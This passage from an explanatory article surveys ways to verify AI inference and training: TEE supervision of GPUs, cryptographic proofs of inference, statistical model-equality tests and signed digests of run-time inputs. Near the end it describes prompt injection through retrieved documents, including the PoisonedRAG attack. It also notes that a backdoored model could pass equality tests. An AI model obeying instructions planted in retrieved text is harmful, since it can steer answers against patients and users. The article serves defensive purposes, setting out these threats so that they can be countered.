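VeriAttn also has to check the exponentials in a model's attention layers, which decide how much weight each earlier token gets. If the GPU claims that *yᵢ* is the exponential of the score *sᵢ*, the TEE picks secret whole numbers *aᵢ* and tests whether

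log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

again within a tolerance. This takes one logarithm for each row of scores instead of one exponential for each score.

Chen and colleagues tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running the whole model inside the CPU's TEE. That baseline is very slow, so the result doesn't show how VeriAttn compares with a confidential GPU. Users must still trust Intel, and they need other methods to keep the model and the input private. The design would suit somebody with older GPUs and public data better than it would suit the hospital.

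### Spot checks on training

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a CPU's TEE to supervise training on GPUs without a confidential mode. They want to prove that a company used differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on a model by capping its contribution to each training step and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out.

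In their design, the GPU does the heavy calculation for each step. The TEE keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise and repeats a random selection of steps to check them. If it checks each step with probability *p*, it catches at least one of *M* bad steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With *p* at 5%, the method would have a 92% chance of catching a company that cheated on 50 steps, but only a 23% chance if the company cheated on five. On small language models, the method took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Training entirely inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long.

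Ge and colleagues accept that some cheating will go unnoticed. They argue that a cheater gains too little from fewer than 50 bad steps to bother, because in their experiments 50 steps improved accuracy by at most 2.3 points and leaked no measurable extra information about the training data. But the attacker in those experiments was trying to make the model more accurate, and someone who wanted to expose a particular patient would use the steps differently. Under the paper's worst-case formula, with 1,000 records and cheating on 0.5% of the steps, the privacy loss could be 141 times the promised limit.

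A dishonest GPU could also exploit the tolerance for rounding by pushing the model slightly in the same direction at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it measures on checked steps and stops training if the total gets too large.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a digest, then proves that those weights turn a given prompt into a given output. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the computation.

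These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the same number of tokens for the hospital's model would take about 200 seconds and cost about 14 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that covers a 400-billion-parameter model.

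| System | Largest model described | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 s for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which 16 billion are used per token | 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg puts it at 41 to 50 times as long for Sable, and Song cites 71 to 93 times as long for FlashProve compared with a fast commercial setup. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token after each stretch of 1,024.

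The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the equations behind them have to be exact. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The hospital would have to serve this version and evaluate it again. Song considers this requirement a basic flaw, since a provider that honestly runs the ordinary model may be unable to produce a proof.

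Song's own design checks random samples of the ordinary computation instead. Its default guarantee covers only cases where at least half of the computation, measured by the work required, is wrong. Each sample then has at most a 1/2 chance of missing the problem, so 105 samples reduce the chance of missing it to at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. This many samples are needed because a dishonest provider could generate a huge number of proofs and submit only one that passes. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples for each of the three kinds of check. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

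*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to the whole computation, then opens only the values along a path through the network. The provider can make the commitment in 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving each 512-token challenge takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, which would be about two and a half hours for the hospital's model. Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the model came from the committed data, which could still be poisoned.

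None of these systems hides patient notes from the machine that produces the proof, because that machine has to run the model on the notes. The hospital would still need a TEE for privacy. If the prover ran inside one, a flaw in the chip could still expose the notes, but it couldn't make a false answer pass.

### Testing the answers

A customer with no access to the provider's machines can still compare the service's answers with those of the genuine model. One method, called model equality testing, collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether the two sets could have come from the same model. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In 2024 tests of 31 Llama services from nine companies, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights.

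The test requires the genuine weights, so customers of a closed model can only check whether the service's answers have changed over time. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. A backdoored copy that behaves normally without its trigger would pass, so the test is better at catching a provider that cuts costs than one that serves a sabotaged model.

### Inputs that arrive at run time

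The hospital's signed statement covers the patient's notes and the system prompt. The service might also use an adapter for each department, drug guidelines retrieved from a database and laboratory results fetched by a software tool. Any of these could change the draft, so each needs its own digest in the statement.

Duddu and He include the adapter in the model's digest. Their system also uses a second model to check each answer for private information and a third to rewrite answers that contain it, and it signs a separate statement for each model's work. The separate statements matter because the clinician reads the rewritten text. If the system signed a statement only for the first model's answer, the third model could change "stop warfarin" to "continue warfarin" and the evidence would still look complete.

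If a statement contained the plain SHA-256 digest of a short private input, such as a one-word diagnosis, anyone who saw the digest could hash every common diagnosis and look for a match. Adding a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. When an input is private, such as a company's system prompt, Duddu and He assume that its owner publishes a digest for comparison. Users can then check that the prompt hasn't changed without learning what it says.

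A digest also can't show that an input is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes proof that a program ran correctly from proof that it fetched its data from a particular source, and notes that neither shows the data to be correct. If a technician files a potassium result under the wrong patient, the evidence will still prove that the value came from the hospital's laboratory system. Song states that FlashProve-Next's protections don't cover whether tool results are true.

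Retrieved documents can also contain instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Zhou and colleagues cite the PoisonedRAG attack, which added five malicious texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions of documents and produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The signed statement would identify the malicious texts exactly, which would help an investigator but would not protect the patient. The hospital can reduce the risk by retrieving only from guidelines that a named pharmacist has signed and by preventing retrieved text from triggering any action.

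Privacy isn't fully guaranteed either. Some services stream an answer one token per encrypted packet, and the size of each packet reveals the length of the token. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' answers from such traffic and identified the topic of 55%. The hospital avoids revealing token lengths by sending each draft in one piece after the weight check, but the draft's total length is still visible unless the hospital adds padding. When users share cached prompts, faster responses can also reveal what someone else has asked. In the studies they reviewed, Zhou and colleagues found no test of whether a TEE with a shared cache keeps users' prompts private from one another.

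### Guarantees and gaps

| Guarantee | Mechanism | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The files are the ones a named party signed | Digests and signatures | Harmful content added before signing, and old versions unless a policy blocks them |
| The model came from this data and code | Attested training | Poisoned or false records from a genuine source |
| The digest belongs to the right model | Public weights, or an auditor's signed statement | Outsiders can't identify a closed model for themselves |
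| The machine is genuine and started with approved software | Remote attestation | The chip makers' keys and closed firmware, and physical attacks |
| The operator can't read the notes | TEE and encrypted links | Packet sizes, timing and whatever the answer itself reveals |
| An untrusted GPU multiplied correctly | Freivalds' test | Errors within the tolerance, and no privacy without further measures |
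| The committed model produced this answer | Cryptographic proof | High cost, a whole-number version of the model or partial checks, and no privacy from the prover |
| The service behaves like the genuine model | Statistical test | Rare triggers, and providers that recognise the test |
| The answer used these prompts, documents and tool results | A signed digest of each input | Whether the inputs are true or contain hidden instructions |
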